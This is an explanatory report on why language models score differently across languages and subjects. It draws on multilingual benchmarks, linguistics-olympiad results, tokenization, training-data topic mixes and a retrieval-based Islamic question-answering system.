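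Mugaanyi and colleagues suggest that the DOI gap reflects publishing habits. Scientific journals often require DOIs, while humanities publishers have been slower to adopt them, and many books have none. Suppose a model cites 50 real works in each field, and all the scientific works have a DOI but only 30 of the humanities works do. If the model has to give a DOI for every work, at least 20 of its humanities DOIs will be wrong, however good its memory is. Its training text would also contain fewer humanities DOIs.

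The study is also small. It covers five topics in each field, and "humanities" here means philosophy and psychology, while "natural sciences" means medical and biological topics. The researchers measured how far the false DOIs were from the correct ones, but their abstract and results table are inconsistent about which field did worse.

These figures come from GPT-3.5, which is far too old to represent current chatbots, many of which can search the web. In early 2025, the historian Breen wrote that ChatGPT had invented sources a year earlier when he asked for further reading, but no longer did. He was describing his own experience and did not measure a rate. A new study should count invented works separately from false DOIs, and check DOIs only for works that have one.

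### How a linguistics puzzle works

The short puzzle below is in the style of a linguistics olympiad and uses Turkish.

| Turkish | English |
|---|---|
| Kadın işsiz. | The woman is without a job. |
| Çorba tuzsuz. | The soup is without salt. |
| Kahve sütsüz. | The coffee is without milk. |
| Öğrenci kitapsız. | The student is without a book. |

*Tavuk* means "chicken". How do you say "The soup is without chicken"?

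The second word in each sentence ends in *s*, a vowel and *z*, so this ending must mean "without". The first word is the subject, so *çorba* means "soup". The vowel in the ending seems to depend on the noun before it. *İş* and *kitap* both have *i* as their first vowel but take different endings, so the first vowel can't determine the ending.

The noun's last vowel predicts the suffix in every example. *İş* takes *-siz*, *tuz* takes *-suz*, *süt* takes *-süz* and *kitap* takes *-sız*. The last vowel of *tavuk* is *u*, as in *tuz*, so it takes *-suz* and the answer is *Çorba tavuksuz*.

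We can change the spelling to stop a model from answering from memory. If we swap *a* with *o*, *ı* with *u*, *t* with *k* and *s* with *v* throughout, the answer becomes *Çarbo kosıtvız*. The puzzle can be solved the same way, but knowing Turkish no longer helps much.

Swapping vowels at random could make the puzzle unsolvable. In Turkish, words whose last vowel is *a* or *ı* take the ending with *ı*, while words whose last vowel is *o* or *u* take the ending with *u*. Swapping one pair with the other keeps this pattern.

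### Reasoning or memory?

*LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, with up to six respellings of each. It builds on LINGOLY, which has 1,133 questions from 90 of the olympiad's puzzles, according to *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025). Such puzzles were already hard for models in their original spelling. In *UNVEILING* (2025), GPT-4o averaged 49% and Llama 2 7B averaged 7%.

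On LINGOLY-TOO, the best scores fell from about 59% with the original spelling to 48% after respelling. GPT-5 scored highest on the respelled problems, with 81% at the easiest level and 31% at the hardest. Answers had to be exactly right, so Claude Opus 4.1 got no credit for translating "your iguana", with a plural "your", into the Ulwa language as *kahmana* instead of *kahmanama*.

Several results suggest that models partly relied on memory. When Khouja and colleagues removed information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still got 8% right in the original spelling but only 2% after respelling. Respelling also lowered scores especially sharply for widely spoken languages, by 59 points for both Japanese and Finnish.

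Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation, because scores fell by a similar amount on five new problems that were not yet online. Models could still have used what they knew about the languages.

Unfamiliar spelling can also make a puzzle harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Khouja and colleagues gave six fairly easy problems to 172 people, who scored 5.7 points lower on the respelled versions. Models trained to reason lost about as much on the same problems. Part of the 11-point fall on the full test may therefore come from the unfamiliar spelling itself.

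### The 2026 linguistics olympiad

Newer models have improved enormously on this kind of task. On the 2025 International Linguistics Olympiad, GPT-5 Pro got only 8 of 98 questions right without internet access, according to the blogger yongzx, in *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*

Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026), in *The IOL-AI Challenge*, tested models on the 2026 problems before they were published. Members of the official jury marked five sets of answers without knowing which system had produced each one. They used the students' marking scheme, which also gives points for explaining the rules.

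| System | Jury score out of 100 | Result by the students' standard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 | Gold medal (70.0 or more) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 | Silver medal (58.4 or more) |
| Best answers from four medium-sized open models | 20.3 | No award (35.3 needed) |
| Winner of a contest for small models | 5.9 | Bottom 5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 would have come fourth among the students. In an automatic check, 68.1% of its answers matched the key exactly, compared with 43.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 35.8% for Kimi K2.6, the best large open model on that measure. The improvement since GPT-5 Pro is clearly large, but its exact size is uncertain because the 2025 and 2026 problems were different.

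The open models were still far behind. Even the score of 20.3 is inflated, because the researchers used the answer key to pick the best of the four models' answers for each task.

Claude's score probably did not come from prior knowledge of the languages. Only two of the five appeared in the large web collections that Sánchez and colleagues examined, with less than a megabyte of text each. Removing the languages' names and background information lowered Claude's automatic score by 3 points, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a large fall or a rise.

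Claude still performed unevenly. It earned 19 of 20 points on family terms in Sakurabiat, a language of Brazil, but only 10.5 on colour words in Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea. The jury noticed that models sometimes explained the same rule differently in different parts of a problem. This may be partly because they were prompted for a separate explanation each time.

None of the models identified the affix *-a-*, which marks events in the more distant past in Komnzo, another language of Papua New Guinea, though some students did. A model can therefore reach a gold-medal score and still miss part of the grammar, which would matter to a linguist using its analysis.

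### Ambiguous sentences

Analysing a sentence can also mean recognising how speakers are likely to understand it. In "Someone shot the servant of the actress who was on the balcony", either the servant or the actress could have been on the balcony. English speakers usually choose the actress, while Korean and Japanese speakers usually choose the servant once they have read the whole sentence.

Yoo, Kim and Song (2025), in *Multilingual capabilities of GPT*, tested five OpenAI models on 210 sentences of this kind in each language. They varied the wording of the questions and the order of the options because either can affect a model's choice. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o followed the English preference in English but also applied it to Korean, and they had no clear preference in Japanese. The newer but smaller o1-mini and o3-mini followed the English pattern in all three languages.

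The models failed to match how Korean and Japanese speakers usually understand such sentences, but both readings are grammatical, so these results are not error rates. All five models are now old. A high score on olympiad puzzles would not show that newer models have solved this problem, because the puzzles test whether a model can find a rule, and no rule of grammar requires the reading that speakers prefer.

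## How much of the gap comes from the language of the question?

The language of the question probably explains little of the gap on multiple-choice questions for the strongest current models, at least in the languages that developers test. For smaller models, and in languages such as Wolof and Yoruba, it can lower scores by more than most differences in subject do. The effects of language and subject are easy to confuse because people often ask about religion and culture in languages such as Arabic or Urdu, or about texts written in them, while researchers mostly test science in English.

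### Separating subject from language

Suppose a researcher asks a model science questions and religion questions, both in English and in a low-resource language, one with little digital text available for training. The scores below are invented.

| Invented example | English | Low-resource language | Loss from language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Religion | 84% | 62% | 22 points |
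| Science minus religion | 6 points | 18 points | 12 points |

The model scores 90% on science in English. It scores 6 points lower on religion in English, and 10 points lower on science in the low-resource language. If these losses simply added up, it would score 90 − 6 − 10 = 74% on religion in the low-resource language. It scores 62%, and statisticians call the extra 12-point loss an interaction.

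The gap between science questions in English and religion questions in the low-resource language is 28 points. Of these, 6 come from the subject alone, 10 come from the language alone, and 12 appear only when the two are combined. Someone who compared only these two sets of questions might wrongly attribute the whole gap to religion.

The extra loss is harder to measure than an ordinary gap because it depends on four scores rather than two. With 500 separate questions per score, the extra loss has a margin of error of 6.9 points, compared with 4.2 for the subject gap in English.

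Most existing tests provide only one or two of the four scores. Atif and colleagues covered religion in two languages, Abdelaal and colleagues covered it only in Arabic, and the original MMLU covers many subjects but only in English. None of these tests can separate the two effects on its own.

### The same questions in many languages

In *MMLU-ProX*, Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) translated 11,829 questions from MMLU-Pro into 28 languages. Every version has the same questions, so a lower score in one language can't be due to harder subjects or exams. The table shows four of the models they tested, all from 2024 or 2025.

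| Model | English | Arabic | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8% | 74.1% | 74.5% | 71.9% | 53.4% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5% | 76.2% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 57.0% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.6% | 72.4% | 71.6% | 63.4% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.7% | 51.0% | 55.4% | 49.0% | 31.6% | 28.5% |

GPT-4.1 lost about 6 points in Arabic but 37 in Wolof, a language of Senegal. Few of the subject gaps measured in English are nearly as large as the loss in Wolof.

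DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, scored almost the same in English as DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. But R1 scored 21 points lower in Wolof than in English, while V3 scored 32 points lower. Reasoning doesn't always help, though. Qwen3-32B's score in Yoruba fell from 25.7% to 18.8% when it reasoned before answering.

Some of the lowest scores came from InternLM3-8B, a small model that scored 0.6% in Yoruba and 0.0% in Czech. Guessing among ten options would give about 10%, so the model must usually have failed to give a readable answer, and these scores don't measure its knowledge.

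*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) did the same for the original, easier MMLU, in 42 languages including English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives recent results on this test as a percentage of each model's English score.

| Model | Spanish | Arabic | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
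| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Even if Claude Fable 5.2 had a perfect score in English, it would lose only 1.5 points in Yoruba, so the language of the question can't explain a large gap between subjects for this model on this kind of question. For Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the four models, the loss could be as much as 13 points.

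Anthropic got these figures by running all four models at maximum reasoning effort, which many users won't use. It also left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that went unanswered. These made up as much as 1.7% of the total, which is about as large as the loss it reports for Fable 5.2 in Yoruba. *Global MMLU* does not include Wolof.

An average over many languages can be high even when a model does poorly in one of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average of 94.0% across 42 languages. A model that scored 95% in 41 of them and 53% in the last would have the same average.

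### Questions written in the language

Translated tests can't show whether a model knows what a local student or driver is expected to know. For *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 197,243 questions in 44 languages from school exams, professional exams and tests such as those for a driving licence. Native speakers of each country's official languages wrote the questions, and about two thirds may depend on regional knowledge, such as local law, history or business practice.

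The researchers tested models on a sample of 22,635 questions, and GPT-4o scored highest, at about 77%. By June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had reached 90.5%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). It scored 93.2% on *Global MMLU*, but the 2.7-point difference does not measure local knowledge, because the two tests contain different questions.

A low score in one language on *INCLUDE* might mean that the model is weak in that language or that the country sets harder exams. Translated questions are better for measuring the effect of language, while native questions better measure how useful a model is to people who live in the country.

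The language of the instructions can also affect a model's score, even when the questions stay the same. Aya-expanse-8B, a small multilingual model, scored 37.2% with instructions in the same language as the questions and 46.0% with instructions in English. GPT-4o scored one point lower with English instructions, so this may be mainly a problem for weaker models.

### Is the loss larger in the humanities?

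The language of the question may explain some of the gap, but the evidence is weak. Singh and colleagues had people label whether each of 2,850 MMLU questions required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. The labelers judged that 68% of the humanities questions did, compared with about 3% of the STEM questions.

They then measured how much models' scores varied from one language to another. The table gives the average standard deviation, in percentage points.

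| Languages | Culture-dependent questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 3.86 | 3.21 |
| Mid-resource | 4.60 | 3.42 |
| Low-resource | 6.78 | 6.37 |

Scores varied slightly more on culture-dependent questions in all three groups. But the difference was smallest in low-resource languages, where an extra loss for the humanities should matter most. A standard deviation also measures only the spread of scores, not how many points models lost on average.

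Of the questions labelled as requiring cultural knowledge, 86.5% concerned Western culture. A question about American history translated into Yoruba doesn't test what a model knows about Yoruba religion, and the model could lose more or fewer points on questions about that religion.

GPT-4o may lose more accuracy in Arabic on religious questions than on others. On *MMLU-ProX*, it scored 68.3% in Arabic, close to its 68.6% in Spanish and 69.6% in German. When Atif and colleagues asked it about Islamic law, its share of fully correct answers was 18 points lower in Arabic than in English. But these results are hard to compare, because *MMLU-ProX* is multiple choice and the Islamic law test required written answers. GPT-4o's English score on *MMLU-ProX* was also oddly low, at 59.9%, so it is not a good baseline.

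Researchers could settle this with existing tests. *MMLU-ProX* and *Global MMLU* both contain the same questions in each language, sorted by subject, so anyone with a model's answers could calculate how much more accuracy it loses in the humanities than in the sciences when the language changes.

### Little text in the language

A model trained on little text in a language has had fewer chances to learn its vocabulary and grammar, or facts that appear mainly in that language. This probably explains much of the loss in Wolof and Yoruba, but the amount of text predicts a model's score poorly. Nepali comes last, below Wolof, in the ranking of languages by resources that Xuan and colleagues use, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.9% in Nepali, 20 points more than in Wolof. Nepali is related to Hindi and uses the same script, so the model can probably apply much of what it learned from Hindi.

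Larger models also seem to learn more from a small amount of text. The Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters scored 12.6 points higher than the one with 4 billion in English, and 20.5 points higher in Wolof. Part of the Wolof gain may come from the larger model giving readable answers, because the smaller model scored less than 6%, which is worse than guessing.

### Words split into more pieces

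A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers choose the tokens by finding strings of letters that are common in a sample of text. If most of the sample is English, common English words get a token each, while words in other languages are often split into several.

Some scripts are at a disadvantage because their letters take more bytes to encode. In the standard encoding for text, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Hindi letter three. The English word "hello" takes 5 bytes, and the Hindi greeting नमस्ते (*namaste*) takes 18. Many systems split text they have no tokens for into single bytes, so a system with no Hindi tokens would split that greeting into 18 pieces. Real systems usually have some Hindi tokens and need fewer pieces.

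When a tokenizer splits a word into fragments that mean little by themselves, a model has to infer the word's meaning from the combination. The extra tokens also cost users more where developers charge by the token. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) lists higher costs among the disadvantages that speakers of low-resource languages face.

But an unfamiliar script can't be the main reason for the largest losses. GPT-4.1 scored 75.1% in Thai, which has its own script, but only 43.2% in Wolof, which usually uses the Latin alphabet.

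### Facts learned in one language and not recalled in another

A model can recall a fact when asked in English but fail to recall it when asked in Arabic. GPT-4.1 scored 5.7 points lower in Arabic than in English on the same questions, so it got at least 5.7% of them right in English and wrong in Arabic. Failed recall is one possible reason, and translation errors are another.

The effect of a question's language is hard to study with real facts, because researchers can rarely be sure in which languages a model has read them. For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers inserted invented facts into the training text, so they knew exactly where each one had appeared. Models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters both tended to keep what they learned in one language separate from what they learned in others, and the separation began during pretraining.

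The researchers found that a lack of shared tokens was a major barrier to transferring facts between languages. For example, "Paris" is spelled the same in English and French, so a fact about the city can involve the same token in both, but the Arabic name, باريس, shares no letters with it. An intervention based on this finding substantially improved transfer.

The problem persists in larger models. *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs* (Lasik, Dušek and Lango, 2026) tested knowledge transfer from English to Chinese, Japanese, Italian, French, Polish and Czech, and reported that models can't retrieve much of what they learned from English sources when asked in another language. All six languages have plenty of text online, so this can affect far more people than speakers of low-resource languages.

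Models often contain the facts they fail to recall. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), every model tested recalled more when it was allowed to explore a question in several languages, even though it was given no documents.

The usual explanation for the gap is a knowledge barrier, meaning that the model can't reach the fact at all when asked in a second language. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) questions this with the example of a model that answers in Hindi that the organisation Kreeda Bharti dates from 1992. If a barrier stops the model from recognising the name in another language, its answers there should be guesses scattered anywhere from 1500 BC to 2024. If they instead cluster around 1992, the model probably has some access to the fact but is less certain of it. In that case, asking several times and taking the most common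 answer might help.

### Translations that lose meaning or assume another culture

A model may answer wrongly because the question was badly translated. Singh and colleagues had professionals review Google's translations of MMLU into Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, and the reviewers edited 38.5% of the questions. Many of these edits may only have made the wording more natural, so the share of questions that translation had made unanswerable could be much lower.

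Translation could also lower scores more in some subjects than in others. Xuan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.7 translate their questions, and two professional translators then rated a sample from all 14 subjects in each of 15 languages. Only the Yoruba translation of the law questions was poor enough for the team to redo it completely. That is a single case, but legal terms often have no exact equivalent in another language, while equations stay the same.

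Even a perfect translation doesn't change which country a test question is about. Nearly three quarters of the MMLU questions about Western culture require knowledge of the United States. A Yoruba speaker with a question about inheritance is more likely to need Nigerian law, and a model's score on American law in Yoruba does little to predict whether it will answer correctly about Nigerian law.

Atif and colleagues found that every model did worse on Islamic law in Arabic than in English. Translation problems can't easily explain this, because their source was in Arabic and any meaning lost in translation should have lowered the English scores. They used GPT-4o to translate the Arabic questions and answers into English, and people then checked the translations.

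### Would more text in the language close the gap?

Training on more text in a language may not be enough to remove the loss, even if scarce text causes it. *Jais 2* describes a model trained on more Arabic text, with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens designed for the language. Abdelaal and colleagues tested Jais-2-70B on questions built from Arabic texts, which avoided translation problems. It still scored 30 points below Gemini 3 Flash, a general model, and the other Arabic models also trailed the best general ones. In the study by Atif and colleagues, even the two Arabic-focused models, Fanar and ALLaM, did better in English.

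This is good evidence that specialising in a language is not enough, but more text might still help. Jais 2 was trained on 600 billion tokens of Arabic and 1.6 trillion tokens of other web text, mathematics and code, so Arabic made up only about 27% of the total. Its developers say they used far less text overall than comparable models. A leading general model could have been trained on more Arabic than Jais 2, even if Arabic was a much smaller share of its training text. Fanar and ALLaM are also small, with 9 billion and 7 billion parameters.

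A fair test would be to train two models of the same size on the same total amount of text, one with much more Arabic than the other, and then ask both about Islam and science in Arabic and English. The choice of Arabic text would also matter, because billions of words of news might improve a model's Arabic without improving its answers about which hadith are weak.

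## Is the gap caused by what models read in training?

What models read in training explains only part of the gap. A shortage of training text explains many failures on exact facts that appear in few documents, such as the conditions that one legal manual sets for a contract. It is a poor explanation for a gap between whole subjects, because a large web collection that researchers sorted by topic has slightly more text about religion than about science. Letting a model look up sources helps a lot with some religious questions and hardly at all with others.

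### How a model learns a fact

During pretraining, each piece of text adjusts the model's parameters only slightly. A model therefore usually learns little from a single mention of a fact, and later adjustments can erase what it learned. Researchers call facts that appear in only a few documents "long-tail knowledge."

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how models' accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of relevant training documents. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They did this for thousands of questions, using models whose training text is public. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and over 55% when there were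 around 10,000.

These counts are too high, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the researchers checked 300 documents by hand, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so the questions about rare facts were not harder in themselves.

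To test the cause directly, Kandpal and colleagues then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a collection of English web pages, deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, and trained a new model on what was left. The new model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, the two models differed little, because the original had also done badly. The deletions removed about 30% of the collection, so the new model also had less training overall, but this can't easily explain why accuracy fell mainly on the well-documented facts.

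A model can read a lot about a subject without learning a particular fact about it. For the rarest facts, the number of documents that mentioned only Dante, or only Florence, did not predict accuracy. By the same logic, a model could read millions of pages about Islam and still not know which conditions a certain Hanafi jurist listed.

The wording of the training text probably matters as well. A model that has read a verse thousands of times in continuous text has had much practice continuing it, but perhaps much less connecting it to its number. On the multiple-choice Quran questions of Abdelaal and colleagues, DeepSeek v3.2 named the right chapter for a verse 78.5% of the time but picked the right text for a verse number only 41.5% of the time. The wrong options were also harder to rule out in the verse-number questions, so wording may explain only part of the difference. Kandpal and colleagues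 counted documents rather than different wordings, so their results can't show how much variety in wording a model needs.

### Model size

A small model can fail to recall facts that appear many times in its training data. The BLOOM models come in several sizes, all trained on the same collection of text. On facts with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest model was over four times as accurate as one with 560 million parameters.

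The same thing may explain some of the failures on the Quran. Claude Opus 4.5 got 94.6% of the Quran questions right, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, got 53.8%. Anthropic doesn't publish either model's training text, but Haiku's very likely included the Quran, which is among the most widely available Arabic texts online.

Kandpal and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem. By extending the trend for BLOOM, they estimated how many parameters a model would need to match people on rare facts. Their paper gives two figures, a quadrillion and a quintillion, and even the lower one is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM model. They assumed that only size would change, but later models have improved in other ways too.

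Training on more web pages of the usual kind may not help much. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training collections and found that facts that were rare in one were usually rare in the others, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A model would probably need text from other sources to learn those facts.

### The subjects in an open training collection

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of text into 24 topics. The text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most open training collections rely on. A large language model labelled sample pages, and a small model trained on those labels sorted the whole collection.

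The researchers also measured how two popular quality filters change the mix of topics. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that a model rates as educational. The DCLM filter keeps pages that resemble a reference set, which consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table shows each topic's share of the text.

| Topic | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 4.8% | 8.1% | 5.7% |
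| Literature, philosophy and linguistics | 4.9% | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| History, geography and archaeology | 2.3% | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |

Before filtering, there is slightly more text about religion than about science, and the three religion and humanities topics together have almost three times as much text as science. Both filters increase the share of all three of these topics, but they increase science's share more. After the FineWeb-Edu filter, there is almost twice as much text about science as about religion.

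A topic can make up a larger share of the data after filtering and still lose most of its text. In these experiments, the filters kept about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens. With FineWeb-Edu, religious text lost 75% of its tokens, falling from about 9.6 billion to 2.4 billion. Literature, philosophy and linguistics lost about 82%, and science lost about 42%. If only three documents state a religious ruling, a filter that discards most religious pages could easily remove all three.

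Still, filtering can improve models' answers overall. Wettig and colleagues trained models on the same amount of text with and without each filter, and both filters raised MMLU scores. The paper did not report scores by subject, so we can't tell whether the humanities gained less than science.

### Choosing text to raise a test score

Developers can also choose the mixture of topics directly, and the best mixture depends on the test they want the model to do well on. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture for MMLU.

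The predicted mixture was 26.3% science and technology, more than six times the original share. History rose from 2.3% to 6.7%, religion fell from 4.8% to 3.7%, and literature, philosophy and linguistics fell from 4.9% to 1.5%. The researchers capped each topic's growth at 6.5-fold, so the science share might have been higher without that limit. When they chose the mixture for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the science share fell to 2.3%.

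A developer who selects text to raise an MMLU score could therefore unintentionally cut most of the material on literature and linguistics. But MMLU has many humanities questions, so a cut that made those answers much worse would also lower the score. The researchers caution that the predictions come from small models and may not hold for large ones.

### What leading developers use

The companies that make the leading models don't publish how much of their training text covers each subject. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system that answers questions about Islam, lists this among the limits of its comparison with OpenAI and Google models. Developers may add books, licensed journals or text written by other models, any of which could greatly change each subject's share. The open collection shows that religious text is not scarce on the web, but it doesn't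 show how much of that text GPT-5 or Claude was trained on.

The balance between subjects may also differ by language. In *Fanar 2.0*, a paper on a set of Arabic models from Qatar, Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) report that Arabic makes up about 0.5% of web content, compared with about 46% for English, and that the shortage is especially severe in science and technology. If the amount of text on each subject in a language determined the gap between subjects, models should be unusually weak at science in Arabic. They may avoid this by using science they learned in English.

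### Does more text about a subject mean better answers?

Results from history and linguistics also fit poorly with the idea that models do worse on subjects with less training text. On the Seshat history questions, GPT-4-Turbo did better on the earliest societies than on recent centuries, even though people have written far more about recent centuries. The amount of text therefore wasn't the main influence on its scores.

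In linguistics, Claude Opus 4.8 did very well on olympiad problems in languages with almost no text online, since the problems contained the examples it needed. But if a linguist asks which dialects of a language lack a certain vowel, the model has to know the answer or look it up, so scarce text could explain failures on questions of that kind. Wettig and colleagues grouped linguistics with literature and philosophy, so their figures don't show how much text about linguistics there is.

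### Scripture and specialist books

The kind of text probably matters more than the amount. Many websites reproduce the Quran, and sermons, articles and forum posts quote its verses in many contexts. But a twelfth-century legal manual may exist online only as scanned images. Software has to convert these to text before a model can learn from them, and that can introduce errors, especially with old print or handwriting.

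Copyright and paywalls keep other material out of training data. A medieval author's words are out of copyright, but a modern translation or an editor's notes may not be. Academic journals often charge for access, and archives hold many documents that nobody has scanned. Science has paywalled journals too, but textbooks, lecture notes and exercise websites repeat its basic results in many wordings, whereas the list of conditions in one jurist's book may appear nowhere else.

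The topic shares don't capture this difference, because a page of church announcements and a page from a legal commentary both count as religion. Across all topics, personal blogs made up 22.9% of the collection and academic writing only 2.7%, so much of the text about religion may also be informal.

Differences between the source texts help explain why GPT-5 got 98.0% of the multiple-choice Quran questions right but only 47.1% of the written questions about the conditions for a contract or ruling. The Quran is a single text with many copies, while the legal questions were about particular books, some of them uncommon online.

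The two tests also used different formats, so a better test would ask for the conditions twice, once from memory and once with the relevant page of the book in the prompt. If the model succeeded only with the page, its problem was recalling the list.

### Retrieval as a test of the cause

Kandpal and colleagues ran a test of this kind on general knowledge questions. They gave GPT-Neo, a family of older models, the Wikipedia passage containing each answer. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare facts. With the passage, the models did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people had.

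An ordinary search program that picked three paragraphs by matching words also improved accuracy at every level of rarity, although it was somewhat less likely to find the right paragraph for a rare fact.

A large improvement from search shows that a model can use a fact it could not recall, but the model may still have read that fact in training and failed to retain it. A small improvement is even harder to interpret, because the search may have found the wrong passage or the model may have misused the right one.

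### Fanar with and without lookup

The Fanar models from Qatar allow a rough test on religious questions. Abdelaal and colleagues tested Fanar-Sadiq, which looks up Islamic sources, and two Fanar models listed as not doing so.

| Subject | Fanar | Fanar-C-2-27B | Fanar-Sadiq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quran | 56.9% | 41.9% | 94.4% |
| Hadith | 66.5% | 60.7% | 72.9% |
| Fiqh | 74.5% | 59.5% | 77.4% |

It isn't clear which model is the right comparison. The first Fanar models had 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the second generation has 27 billion and builds on Google's Gemma 3. Abdelaal and colleagues don't specify the version they list as "Fanar", and the developers of Fanar-Sadiq don't specify which version runs inside it. The earlier platform described in *Fanar* (2025) also had a simpler retrieval system for religious questions, so the model listed as "Fanar" might have used retrieval too.

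The choice of baseline matters most for Islamic law (fiqh), where lookup appears to add 3 points compared with Fanar but 18 compared with Fanar-C-2-27B. On questions about the Quran, it adds 38 or 53 points, a large gain with either baseline.

The biggest gain is therefore on the text easiest to find online. Fanar's developers trained it on a large amount of Arabic, so its training data almost certainly included the Quran many times over. Its low score without lookup is probably due to poor recall rather than a lack of training text.

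The results for individual tasks show what lookup changed.

| Task | Fanar | Fanar-Sadiq | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the text of a numbered verse | 39.9% | 93.2% | +53.3 |
| Name the surah a verse comes from | 75.3% | 95.7% | +20.4 |
| Fill in a missing word in a hadith | 79.9% | 97.6% | +17.7 |
| Grade the authenticity of a hadith | 40.1% | 47.4% | +7.3 |
| Name the collection a hadith comes from | 62.3% | 62.8% | +0.5 |
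| Name the chapter of the collection | 83.7% | 83.7% | 0.0 |
| Compare schools of law | 71.4% | 65.7% | −5.7 |

Lookup helped most when the answer was the exact wording of a text. The drop in the score for comparing schools is probably meaningless. Nearly all the models' scores on that task are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the task had only about 35 questions and that Fanar-Sadiq got two fewer right.

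The result for hadith collections is more surprising, because the name of the collection is the kind of fact that a search should find. Fanar-Sadiq filled in 97.6% of the missing words, so it must often have found the hadith itself. But its library also contains religious rulings and articles that quote hadith, and one of those passages could supply a missing word without naming the collection. The unchanged score is therefore better evidence about this search system than about what Fanar learned in training.

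### How the verse lookup works

Fanar-Sadiq uses ordinary software for tasks that need an exact answer. Suppose someone asks for verse 5 of Surah al-Tariq. A language model first classifies the question as a request for a Quran verse. The software then identifies al-Tariq as chapter 86, checks that the chapter has a fifth verse, and copies the verse from a database, so the model doesn't have to reproduce it from memory.

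A small model translates questions about numbers, such as how many verses a section contains, into database queries, and the database does the counting. Abbas and colleagues tested this on questions from real users. The model wrote correct queries for all 62 requests to find verses. It got 57 of the 74 counting questions right without example queries and 70 with five.

Errors can also occur before the lookup starts. In a test on 705 real questions, the classifier chose the right category 90.1% of the time. If it labels a request for a verse as a general question, the exact lookup may never run.

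### The inheritance calculator

Fanar-Sadiq handles inheritance in a similar way. A language model reads the question and lists the heirs, and a conventional program applies the rules for fixed shares, remainders and adjustments.

When jurists disagree, the program gives more than one result, since a single result would hide the disagreement. Suppose a man leaves only a wife and a daughter. The wife receives 1/8 and the daughter 1/2, which leaves 3/8 of the estate. If the surplus goes only to the daughter, she ends up with 7/8. If the wife shares in it proportionally, she ends up with 1/5 and the daughter with 4/5.

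Abbas and colleagues compared the calculator's results with published religious rulings on actual estates, using GPT-5 to judge whether they matched. The calculator matched 802 of 883 rulings in one run and 747 of 884 in another with a different setup. Some mismatches may come from errors in extracting the details of a case rather than from the calculator.

The full system did less well on the multiple-choice inheritance questions from QIAS 2025. It scored 72.2%, compared with 63.5% for Fanar-2-27B alone and 94.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools. The calculator contains the rules, so missing knowledge can't explain most of the remaining errors. The researchers suspect the system often calculated the right shares but chose the wrong answer option. It could also have misread who the heirs were.

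### Gains on other religious questions

The developers' own comparison with Fanar-2-27B covers four more tests.

| Test | Fanar-2-27B | Fanar-Sadiq | Gemini 3 Pro, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic culture, multiple choice | 72.5% | 85.5% | 84.4% |
| Islamic ethics, multiple choice | 83.2% | 94.2% | 95.6% |
| Islamic knowledge, written answers | 48.2% | 65.4% | 56.6% |
| Religious rulings, written answers | 44.5% | 65.1% | 67.0% |

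The gains are largest when the model has to write an answer rather than choose from options. On written answers about Islamic knowledge, Fanar-Sadiq also beat Gemini 3 Pro by almost 9 points. Gemini is generally a much stronger model, so this suggests that it too lacked facts that the sources could supply.

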